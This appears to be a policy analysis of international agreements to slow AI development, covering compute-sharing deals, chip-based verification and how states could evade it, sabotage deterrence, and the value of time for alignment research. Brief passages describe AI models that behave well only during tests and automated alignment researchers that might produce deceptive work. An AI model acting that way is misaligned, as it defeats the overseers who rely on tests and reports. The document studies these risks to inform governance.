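The United States would still be ahead, but its compute advantage over China would shrink from ten times to less than two. The world's total compute would grow about 10,000-fold, so the United States would have over 4,000 times as much as before. An American official who cared about wealth might be delighted, while one who cared about relative power would see a serious loss.

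#### If the deal collapsed

Forethought worries most about Plan A collapsing. If America and China kept their new data centres and resumed racing, China would be in a much better position to win than it is today. If they destroyed the new machines, as the plan intends, China would fall back to a tenth of America's compute but would keep the published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought fears that a Chinese victory would produce a single global dictator. It still considers this objection far from decisive, because it expects Plan A to reduce the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the danger of such a dictatorship.

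The same figures give Beijing a reason to worry. If the United States cheated, China's main threat would be to destroy the American data centres, and it would expect to lose its own in return. That would leave China with a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half. American leaders would know that Chinese leaders might hesitate to carry out the threat for this reason.

#### Whether any division would satisfy both

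Kokotajlo considers the terms open to bargaining. Americans who find the plan too generous could demand a larger share of compute or some other concession. Friedman would answer that better terms for the United States are worse terms for China. But if the race is dangerous enough, both countries could still prefer a deal to racing.

Suppose a safe future with AI is worth 100, which the two countries can divide, and a race would give everything to the winner. The race has a 20% chance of destroying both. If it ends safely, the United States thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and China thinks its own chance is 50%. At least one of them is too optimistic. Given these beliefs, racing is worth 56 to the United States and 40 to China, so a deal could give each at least that much, with 4 left to bargain over. If the risk of destruction were below about 17%, their demands would total more than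 100 and no division would satisfy both.

Kokotajlo gives Plan A itself a 15% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the deal would be worth 85, and agreement would be possible only if the race carried a risk of at least 29%. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current conditions. If the race carried a 50% risk, the two governments' demands would total only 60, well below the deal's value of 85. Friedman is right that a shared danger does not determine how the benefits are divided, but the greater the danger both governments see, the less each can expect to get by refusing a deal.

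Chinese leaders may also want something other than a larger share for their country. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan would make ordinary Chinese people richer while reducing the power of the officials who decide whether to sign. Someone replied that those officials would be in greater danger if America won the race. Friedman thinks they might understand all this and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to better AI from a consortium that exposes sensitive research. Even so, Kokotajlo leaned towards thinking that the United States was less likely than China to want a deal.

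### Sharing benefits without spreading the means to race

A coalition can offer many things besides algorithms. They differ in how easily the coalition can stop providing them and how much they help the recipient compete in the AI race. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| What the leader shares | Can it stop later? | Does it help the recipient race? |
|---|---|---|
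| **Income or medicines** | Yes | Very little |
| **Use of models on the leader's computers** | Yes, immediately | Somewhat, through distillation or help with AI research |
| **Chips with a remote off switch** | Yes, if the switch works | Yes, until the leader uses the switch |
| **Model weights** | No | Yes |
| **Research methods** | No | Yes, if it has enough chips |

The benefits that are safest to give are also the easiest to withdraw. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could let the laggard use its AI without explaining how it works. This would resemble paying money, because the laggard would learn little. The gap could then widen until the leader no longer needed the laggard's cooperation. American allies found out in June 2026 how quickly such access can end. A benefit that keeps the recipient able to race is more credible, but it also makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous.

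Plan A compromises by publishing research methods but not weights. Kokotajlo's reason for withholding the weights is that people who have them can remove a model's safeguards, unlike people who can only use the model. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that companies might respond by choosing research that works only with their own data or hardware, which would defeat much of the purpose of sharing.

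The recipient could also get leverage by keeping its own chip factories or hosting data centres that the leader depends on. It could then accept money or access to models and still have a way to respond if either stopped. For a rival such as China, limits on the leader's own progress would matter even more, since they would prevent the gap from widening. Countries that supply the chip industry already have leverage, and Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to use it to bargain for security guarantees and a share of the profits. A deal for restraint would therefore include payments to them as well as to China.

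Friedman would start with smaller exchanges that either side can reverse. For example, the United States could relax some export controls on condition that China gave inspectors limited access to declared civilian data centres. If China then shut the inspectors out, the United States could cancel the next shipment of chips, though it could not recover those already delivered.

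## Whether members can check each other and contain outsiders

Trading chips for inspections helps only if inspectors can tell whether the other country is keeping its promises and can find what it has hidden. The coalition would also need a way to contain countries that never joined. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it for most of two decades.

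### A ban without inspections

The United States gave up its germ weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and no outsider had the right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one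 of its senior scientists, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, another of its leaders, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had kept its word but could not prove it without inspections.

An AI coalition could not wait 15 years for a defector to expose cheating, but AI hardware would be easier to look for than the equipment used to make biological weapons. A fermenter that makes vaccines can also make anthrax, and many countries can build one. Advanced AI, by contrast, needs many thousands of specialised chips, and fewer than 20 factories make the best of them.

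### What inspectors would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most without AI chips, and satellite pictures rarely show which ones have them. A developer could also spread one training run over many small sites. To track the chips, officials could register each one at the factory. Inspectors could then visit the data centre that bought them, check a random sample of serial numbers and install cameras. American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile factories in much the same way.

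According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the Trump administration adopted rules in January 2026 that require chipmakers to identify their customers, as banks do, and to vouch for the physical security of the sites that receive the chips. Scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) think that inspectors can verify, or soon will be able to verify, how much compute a developer has, where it is and how much of it is used for training.

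#### Telling training from ordinary use

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is being used for. One idea is to measure its electricity use, because training usually uses more of a chip's capacity than running a finished model does. But a government could disguise training by slowing it down. If training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and running a model uses 20%, the government could train at half speed to match the 20%, though training would take twice as long.

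A sturdier method builds on the slow cables suggested for MIRI's treaty. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, since text takes up little space. But to train a model together, the groups would have to exchange updates to it. One update to a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which would take 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes per second. Ordinary training needs a new update every few seconds.

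But developers have learned to compress these updates and send them less often. If methods that work on smaller models also worked at this size, the limit might slow training only about tenfold. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests aiming for checks that make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. Inspectors could lower the speed limit further, but this would start to interfere with permitted uses such as generating video.

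Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a more precise check that would protect each country's secrets:

1. Devices in the data centre record a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each batch of work. The code reveals nothing about the data, but if the operator later substitutes different data, the code will not match.
2. Inspectors choose some batches at random.
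3. The operator sends the real data and programs for those batches to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
4. The neutral data centre confirms that everything matches the codes, checks the work and reports only whether it broke the rules.

Random checks work well because a large training run is hard to fit into a few batches. If 1% of batches belong to a forbidden run, checking 300 batches at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one forbidden batch.

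The neutral data centre is the difficult part. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so each country would worry that the other had hidden something in the hardware. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could, in as little as several months, build monitoring devices that sit outside the AI chips. They judge that states cannot verify detailed rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train models across many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work.

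#### What is ready

*Mechanisms to Verify* gives rough development times for many methods. The table combines them with the judgements of Harack and colleagues.

| What inspectors check | Could start within months | Needs about one to three years | Longer or speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Sales records, registers and counts | Tamper-proof boxes with a monitoring processor, added to existing chips | New chips with secure monitoring built in |
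| **Data centres** | Visits, cameras and satellite images | Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves | Protection of model weights against the most capable spies |
| **Training runs** | Slow connections between groups of chips, or switching chips off | Recognising approved work by its pattern of power use | A neutral data centre, or chips that can run models but not train them |
| **Research** | Interviews, auditors in laboratories and protection for whistleblowers | Few methods specific to research | AI inspectors that both countries trust with secrets |

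The development times date from November 2024 and assume that somebody is doing the work, so a method is not ready just because two years have passed. There has been some progress. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a firm that tests such hardware, describes a field that has moved on to pilot systems. But a five-year effort that began now would end in late 2031, about three years after Kokotajlo expects AI to have fully automated AI research.

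A coalition that started sooner, before the verification technology was ready, would have to give inspectors more access. Inspectors might live at data centres, read some of the code and give up contact with their home country for a while, so that any secrets they learned would be out of date by the time they left. This would be much easier if governments kept AI chips away from secret military sites, as both studies advise. Governments could accept such intrusion in an emergency, but it would be far harder politically than accepting automatic checks.

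Research is the hardest activity to verify. An algorithm can fit on a memory stick or in someone's head, and a researcher can improve one without using many chips. Harack and colleagues say interviews and other checks on people are quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. Verification is even harder when companies hide progress from their own governments (see "Whether slower progress gives alignment research useful time").

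### What hidden chips could do

Plan A estimates that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large sites that governments could declare, and that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. How dangerous the remaining 1.5% is depends on whether it is a share of China's chips or the world's. Astral Codex Ten applies the figure to China's chips. But Plan A estimates that in the year before a deal, China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's compute without being clearly caught. China has only about 8% of the world's compute, so 1.5% of the world's total would be nearly a fifth of China's.

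In the plan's scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. The secret Chinese project has about 500,000, which is close to what xAI had at the end of 2025 but only 1/200 of the compute available for open research.

How much this slows the project depends on how well researchers can manage with fewer chips. Suppose the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so that a hundred times fewer chips make it ten times slower. Suppose also that the open programmes were one year of work away from superintelligence when they stopped. The secret project would then take this long to finish:

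| Hidden H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| **240,000** | 1.5% of China's chips | 20 |
| **500,000** | The secret project in Plan A's scenario | 14 |
| **1.5 million** | The authors' middle estimate before allowing for detection | 8 |
| **3 million** | 1.5% of the world's chips | 6 |

The square root is an assumption, but it gives a result similar to the authors' own estimate of more than a decade for the project in the scenario. The comparison overstates how much the coalition would slow a secret project, because companies repeat much of one another's work. If the leading company had a fifth of the world's research chips and could have finished in a year without the others, a secret project with 500,000 chips would need about six years instead of 14.

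#### How better algorithms change the answer

A hidden stock of chips becomes more dangerous every year, even if it never grows, because efficiency improvements reduce the number of chips a given model needs. If efficiency triples every year, the rate cited for MIRI's treaty, a model that today needs 100 times the secret project's chips would come within its reach in about four years. If efficiency takes two years to triple, the wait is more than eight years. Chips also wear out, but losing a tenth of them every year would lengthen the four-year wait by only about five months.

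This is why both MIRI's treaty and Plan A try to slow the improvement of algorithms. A halt has less room for error because its limits are so low. By the calculation used for MIRI's treaty, 500,000 H100s would exceed the treaty's limit on training runs in about half an hour. Almost any secret project of this size could train a model far larger than the treaty allows, so the coalition would have to find the project or rely on the project lacking good algorithmic ideas.

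Better algorithms could eventually let a cheat train advanced AI on ordinary devices. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one leading model today would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could assemble in secret. The largest successful training run spread across separate locations has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading runs, and it used AI chips. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year for three years, training a model as good as today's best would take less than 0.4% of those devices. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, Plan A would limit it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

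#### Whether anyone would notice

A secret project has to start unseen and then stay hidden for years. A site with 500,000 H100s would use roughly 700 megawatts, including servers and cooling, which is most of the output of a large power station. Intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding it. *Mechanisms to Verify* says that searches for data centres may work if the sites have more than 50,000 chips, but that a cheating government would probably use smaller ones. If the chips were split among a hundred sites of 5,000, each site would use about as much power as an ordinary factory. The project would then need more staff, guards and connections between sites, which would give whistleblowers and spies more opportunities. Biopreparat shows that a closed state can keep tens of thousands of people quiet for a long time, though foreign inspectors were not interviewing them.

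Investigators would also have to agree on how many chips China had to begin with. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the figure at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). The gap between the low and high estimates is several times the size of the secret project in Plan A. Beijing could misstate its total by half a million chips and the declaration would still look reasonable from outside. Access to the records of Chinese chipmakers and data centres would narrow the range, so the first declarations would be much less useful than later ones that inspectors had checked.

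### Countries that stay outside

MIRI argues that a coalition can work without including every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. An outsider would have to reproduce the whole chip supply chain to get new chips. Its existing chips would gradually fail, and it could not rent others, because inspectors would see what everyone was running in the coalition's data centres. Members would also forbid their citizens from funding, teaching or working for dangerous projects abroad, since even a few leading researchers could help an outsider considerably.

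The argument is strong if both the United States and China belong, because most countries with many AI chips depend on trade with one or the other. But the argument requires those countries to give up chips they already have, as well as future deliveries. Before a deal, countries other than the United States and China hold about 12% of the world's compute, according to the Forethought figures given earlier. That is eight times the 1.5% that Plan A identifies as a concern. If the coalition missed a twentieth of that 12%, an outsider could have more chips than the secret Chinese project in the scenario. The early members should therefore include every country with large data centres, even those that make no chips.

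#### What smuggling shows

American export controls are the closest existing test of denying chips to an outsider, and large numbers of chips have still reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. In one case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company.

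Epoch AI based the estimate on court cases and reporting about China's grey market. It did not know what share of smuggling investigators had found, so it assumed between 10% and 80%. Even the low end of the estimate is more than the 240,000 chips in the table above. Smugglers also falsify the sales records that Plan A's investigators would use to find chips.

A coalition that included China should do better at curbing chip smuggling. The trade exists because of Chinese buyers, and reselling banned chips is legal inside China today. If Beijing joined and enforced the rules, smugglers would lose their main market, and American inspectors could look for smuggled chips in China itself. If China stayed out, there would be little reason to expect the smuggling to stop.

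#### China's own chips and open models

A coalition without China would face a state that is learning to do without foreign suppliers. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that China is trying to produce nearly every major part of the chip supply chain itself, and that its AI companies use more efficient methods to make up for scarce compute. But the House Select Committee on the CCP reports that China still cannot make leading AI chips in the quantity or quality it wants, and depends on renting foreign cloud computing. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that one of the country's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

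Cloud access is therefore both a weakness in today's controls and a source of leverage. Chinese companies can generally rent chips abroad without breaking American law. A coalition could end these rentals quickly, since it would not have to find and recover hardware. But cutting off foreign chips would give China more reason to build its own.

Chip controls do nothing about models that people can already download. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If a halt began tomorrow, any outsider could start with that model without training anything. Outsiders would still need many chips to improve on it much, so the coalition would keep an important advantage, at least until downloaded models could do most of the work of improving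 AI. Plan A would ban training new open-weight models from 2030, which would keep the problem from growing but would not remove copies already in circulation.

### Threatening sabotage

An inspector can report a forbidden project but cannot stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which the European MSADS proposal extends. A government that saw a rival trying to dominate through AI could spy on the project, damage its training runs with cyberattacks, cut its power or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every project is this vulnerable, no state can expect to finish one that frightens the others. To make the threat safer, the paper suggests that states agree on the steps of escalation in advance and build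 data centres far from cities.

David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, replied in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a clear line and enough time to respond when someone crosses it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that improve AI by themselves, but from outside this may look like normal business at an AI company, and it may lead to superintelligence soon after it starts. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025) add that an attacker could not be sure of success. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and everyone knows that the reply would be devastating. But a cyberattack on an AI project might delay it for only a few weeks, and bombs would not destroy algorithms or copies of a model stored elsewhere.

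According to RAND's research on preventive attack, a government is more likely to strike if it expects a rival to gain a large and lasting advantage and thinks force can prevent this without bringing unbearable harm on itself. Suppose the government would lose 100 if the rival's project succeeded, and it thinks the project has a 60% chance of success. An attack that cut the chance to 30% would reduce its expected loss by 30, so it should attack only if it expects to lose less than 30 from retaliation. If the rival has spread its project over many sites and an attack would cut the chance only to 50%, the expected loss would fall by only 10.

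States that fear sabotage therefore have good reason to disperse and bury their data centres, as Mazarr recommends for the United States. This makes a preventive war less tempting, but it also makes inspections harder and weakens the threat of sabotage that was supposed to restrain every state. A state might also attack before its rival had finished dispersing its data centres.

A coalition could remove some of these difficulties by setting a clear limit that its members can observe. "No more than 16 H100s outside an inspected site" is much easier to judge than "no bid for dominance", and a country can exceed that limit long before it has a dangerous system. The other members would then have time for sanctions and negotiations before anyone considered force. Sabotage might well work against a small outsider with one large data centre. If the outsider were China or the United States, with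 nuclear weapons and perhaps a hundred hidden sites, the coalition would be threatening a war that might not even stop the project.

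## Whether slower progress gives alignment research useful time

Suppose a coalition delays superintelligence by several years, its inspections work, and no outsider builds it first. The delay makes the world safer only if alignment researchers use those years to learn things they would otherwise have learned too late. Their chances of doing so depend on how hard alignment is and which AI systems they can study in the meantime.

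### Three kinds of time

An agreement can give researchers more calendar time or more time with models close to the dangerous ones, or it can increase the alignment work done for each step in capability. Calendar time helps with work that has to happen in sequence, such as experiments that depend on earlier results. Time with models close to the dangerous ones helps if some problems appear only in capable systems. For example, researchers can't learn to catch a model that behaves well only during tests by studying a model too weak to recognise a test. More work per step helps because each generation of models may bring new problems that researchers have to solve before developers build the next one.

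Suppose that developers will go through four generations of models before superintelligence, counting today's, and that a race spends six months on each. An agreement adds six years, which it can distribute in different ways:

| | Total time | Time with today's models | Time with the last models before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 2 years | 6 months | 6 months |
| **Halt now, then a race** | 8 years | 6.5 years | 6 months |
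| **Even slowdown** | 8 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| **Pause before the last step** | 8 years | 6 months | 6.5 years |

With 1,000 alignment researchers, the race allows 500 researcher-years of work on each generation, and the even slowdown allows 2,000. A government could also reach 2,000 without any delay by paying for 4,000 researchers, but they would still have only six months per generation to run experiments one after another.

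MIRI's treaty calls for a halt now, which MIRI would follow with a single monitored project instead of a race. Plan A is closest to the last row, since its longest stop comes once AI matches the best human experts. An early halt is better if researchers mainly need time to think, or can learn enough from today's models. A late pause is better if they need to study systems close to superintelligence, but everyone would have to live with those systems during the research.

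### How the rate of learning changes the value of time

Tan, whose model of the race to deploy AGI appears in an earlier section, uses a simple formula for what waiting achieves:

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

Here π is the chance that the AI is aligned, τ is the number of years of safety research before deployment, and λ is the rate of learning. If λ is 0.1, each year of research has roughly a 10% chance of solving the problem if earlier years have not. The table shows what happens when an agreement extends the research from two years to ten:

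| Rate of learning (λ) | Chance of safety after 2 years | Chance of safety after 10 years | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 a year** | 63% | 99% | 36 |
| **0.1 a year** | 18% | 63% | 45 |
| **0.01 a year** | 2% | 10% | 8 |

The case for a slowdown of about a decade is strongest if alignment is moderately hard. Having ten years instead of two raises the chance of solving it most, by more than 50 percentage points, when λ is about 0.2. The extra time helps less if alignment is easy, because researchers will probably solve it without much help from a coalition, or if it is extremely hard, because even ten years will probably not be enough.

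No one has measured λ. Tan assumes that waiting always produces learning and that λ stays constant, so the formula gives the same value to a year with today's models as to a year with much more capable ones. The formula also doesn't distinguish between a safe system and one that people know is safe. Researchers who had solved alignment but couldn't prove it would struggle to persuade a coalition to end a halt.

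#### What waiting costs

Delay has drawbacks even if the coalition works perfectly. People keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and humanity stays exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. According to Carlsmith, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that, for people alive today, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. His conclusion holds even if the initial risk from AI is 99%, because the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls.

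Carlsmith thinks the case for waiting is stronger. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. By this test, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than these background risks.

In Tan's formula, the yearly reduction stays above 0.75 percentage points for about eight years if λ is 0.5, and for about 26 years if λ is 0.1. These periods shrink to about six and 14 years with Bostrom's background risk of death of 2.5% a year, which Carlsmith considers too high. Someone who cared mainly about future generations would instead compare the reduction with the 0.1% and wait longer. Carlsmith's biggest concern is that the background risk could rise during a slowdown, for example because existing AI makes biological weapons easier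 to build.

### When competitors would wait for safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when competing firms would slow down on their own so that safety research could catch up. In the model, two firms each choose how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents what people know about handling AI, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms are below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

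A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both keep level with the safety threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β), so restraint lowers their profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β). The firms compare this loss with the effective hazard, which is the danger of racing away from the threshold, expressed as a single constant rate.

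| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α** | Both racing and restraint |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Restraint, but not constant racing by both firms |

One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which put the two limits at 0.5 and 1, and an effective hazard of 0.9. Both firms would do better to stay level with the threshold, but only if both do so. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up. It therefore races unless it expects its restraint to change what the rival does, which is a familiar problem in coordination games.

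Faster alignment research makes restraint easier. Suppose the hazard is always 0.9 above the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and constant racing is no longer stable. If g falls to 0.05, the limits rise to 0.95 and 1.9, and restraint is no longer stable. A coalition that pays for alignment research may also strengthen its own agreement, because members give up less by waiting when the wait is short.

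#### Why the danger continues during a pause

In this model, risk depends on how far existing AI systems exceed what people can handle, so stopping development does not remove it immediately. Suppose the leading firm is one year of racing above the threshold and g is 0.25. Safety research then needs four years to catch up. If the chance of disaster is 5% in each of those years, the total chance is about 19%. If the yearly chance instead falls steadily from 5% to zero as the gap closes, the total is about 10%.

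A coalition that stops late must therefore control how people use existing AI systems. It would also find the pause harder to maintain, because the firms in the model stop waiting if they are too far above the threshold.

#### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

AI companies often have more capable models than the ones they have released. If competitors can see only the released models, a firm can race in secret for a while before anyone responds. With g at 0.5, a firm that races in secret for a year while its rival keeps level with the threshold gains a lead equal to six months of racing, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

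The longer a firm can hide its progress, the more it gains by cheating. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, if firms discount future profits at the paper's rate of 3, restraint fails once they can hide progress for more than about 60% of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through evaluators inside the company.

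### How fast AI is advancing

METR, an AI evaluation group, carried out such an evaluation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

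The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI capability. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement.

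METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

If new generations of models arrive twice as fast and alignment research doesn't speed up, researchers can do only half as much work on each generation. An agreement that halved Anthropic's current pace would only restore the pace of 2024 and 2025. AI could also speed up alignment research, but METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Alignment research often lacks clear answers, because a model that is honest and one that has learned to seem honest can give the same replies.

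Faster development also makes voluntary restraint less likely. In the earlier example, g is 0.5 and the hazard is constant at 0.9. If AI doubles the top speed at which firms can advance but does nothing for safety research, what a firm gives up by holding back rises from 0.5 to 1.5. This exceeds the hazard, so the firms race. A coalition would then need penalties or shared benefits to secure restraint that the firms might previously have chosen on their own.

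#### How much outsiders can see

The evaluation also shows how much progress companies can keep from the public and governments. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The concern is understandable, but inspectors from a rival country would need the same sort of evidence.

Even the company developing a model may recognise a danger late. METR thinks the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated AI research, though METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The review came out in November, almost four months after the date it assessed. An agreement that based its limits on what AI can do would need faster reports.

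#### What is known about alignment

On 29 November 2026, the directors of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute published the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the next day. Fischer-Nielsen's *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (2026), in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten, called the letter ominous. The article reported that a recent advance had sped up AI development and that the people behind it risked losing control.

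Alignment remains unsolved, which is why faster development makes loss of control more likely. But we can't tell from this alone how much more time researchers need. Suppose they have worked on alignment seriously for five years, and λ is the yearly rate at which such work solves it. The chance that they would still have no solution is only 8% if λ is 0.5, but 61% if λ is 0.1. The lack of a solution therefore suggests that λ is low. But it could also mean that the field had too few people, too little compute or the wrong models to study, all of which a coalition might be able to change.

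### Who would do the research

Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that safety research advances at the same speed, g, whether firms race or pause. If researchers learn mainly from new models, g would fall during a halt. In the extreme case where g fell to zero, the safety threshold would never catch up and the halt would achieve nothing.

#### Restraint with automated alignment research

Carlsmith wants to combine restraint with alignment research done largely by AI systems. At each stage of development, people have to make sure the next generation of AI will not destroy humanity. If this problem is hard, human alignment researchers would need a very long time to solve it, because they are scarce and slow. Automated researchers could work much faster, but Carlsmith argues that how much time they have would still matter.

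Tan's formula shows why the combination is attractive. Suppose human researchers have a λ of 0.1 and automated research raises it to 0.5. Two years of automated research would then give the same 63% chance of success as ten years of human research. But without restraint, a race might leave only three months between automated researchers and superintelligence, which would give a 12% chance of success at a λ of 0.5.

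Carlsmith also doubts that a strict international agreement could last for decades, because better algorithms would eventually let a secret project catch up even with few chips. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would work on them and they would have less compute for experiments. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, and thinks those years would help alignment research most because researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

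An agreement to slow AI progress has to leave alignment researchers enough computing power and access to capable models. If they use AI systems to automate their research, those systems may be misaligned and produce work that looks sound but is not, which is why MIRI calls relying on them a gamble. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly make such systems safe, and that doing so should be a central aim of alignment work.

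#### The case for decades

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are more pessimistic. They doubt that even the smartest people alive could solve alignment, so they would use a halt to make people more intelligent and have the enhanced researchers work on the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. Biologists would first have to develop the methods and then produce the enhanced people, who would still think at the speed of a human brain.

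Human brains could also be copied into computers, where they could run at high speed and in large numbers. Carlsmith believes this is far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Advanced AI could help, but much of the work depends on slow biological experiments. Enhanced humans or copied brains might also seek power for themselves, as misaligned AI might.

Time alone is a weak argument for a halt of several decades. If λ, the yearly rate of success, is 0.01, thirty years of research gives only a 26% chance of success. At 0.1, the chance is 95%, so a long halt makes sense if ordinary research is slow but steady. At lower rates, the halt has to include something that raises λ, such as enhancing the researchers. MIRI's treaty assumes only that decades might be necessary.

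#### Whether a ban would stop alignment research too

A ban on AI research could harm alignment research, which it is meant to help. Alignment researchers use AI systems as assistants and as experimental subjects, and more capable systems are better for both. Researchers also need compute, money and talented colleagues, all of which might become scarcer if governments shut down most of the AI industry. If alignment turned out to be solvable within a few years, a ban that slowed this research would be a serious mistake.

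Supporters of a halt can answer that officials could make exceptions. If a team showed an independent panel that it needed a large experiment to make further progress, the coalition could build a data centre for that experiment. MIRI's treaty allows some exemptions. But a team that has to apply for each large experiment works more slowly than one that doesn't.

Supporters can also argue that as models improve, a halt is less likely to leave alignment researchers with inadequate tools. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a halt that began now would leave researchers with much better assistants than one that began in November 2025, when MIRI published its treaty. Negotiating a treaty would take at least a year, and by then AI may be as capable as it can safely become. Meanwhile, the danger from existing models is growing.

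### What builds up during a slowdown

A slowdown could also leave less time for alignment research during the most dangerous stage of AI development than if nobody had slowed down. If chips or algorithms accumulate while AI capability stands still, developers could use them all at once when the agreement ends and move through that stage faster. Researchers often call this build-up an overhang. Forethought compares Plan A to halting a fire outside a city, then filling the city with buildings made of dry tinder.

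An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so well that progress speeds itself up, could be fast even without an overhang. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years.

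Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 15 hours. Researchers might have gained a decade but lost nearly all the time they would have had with the last models before superintelligence.

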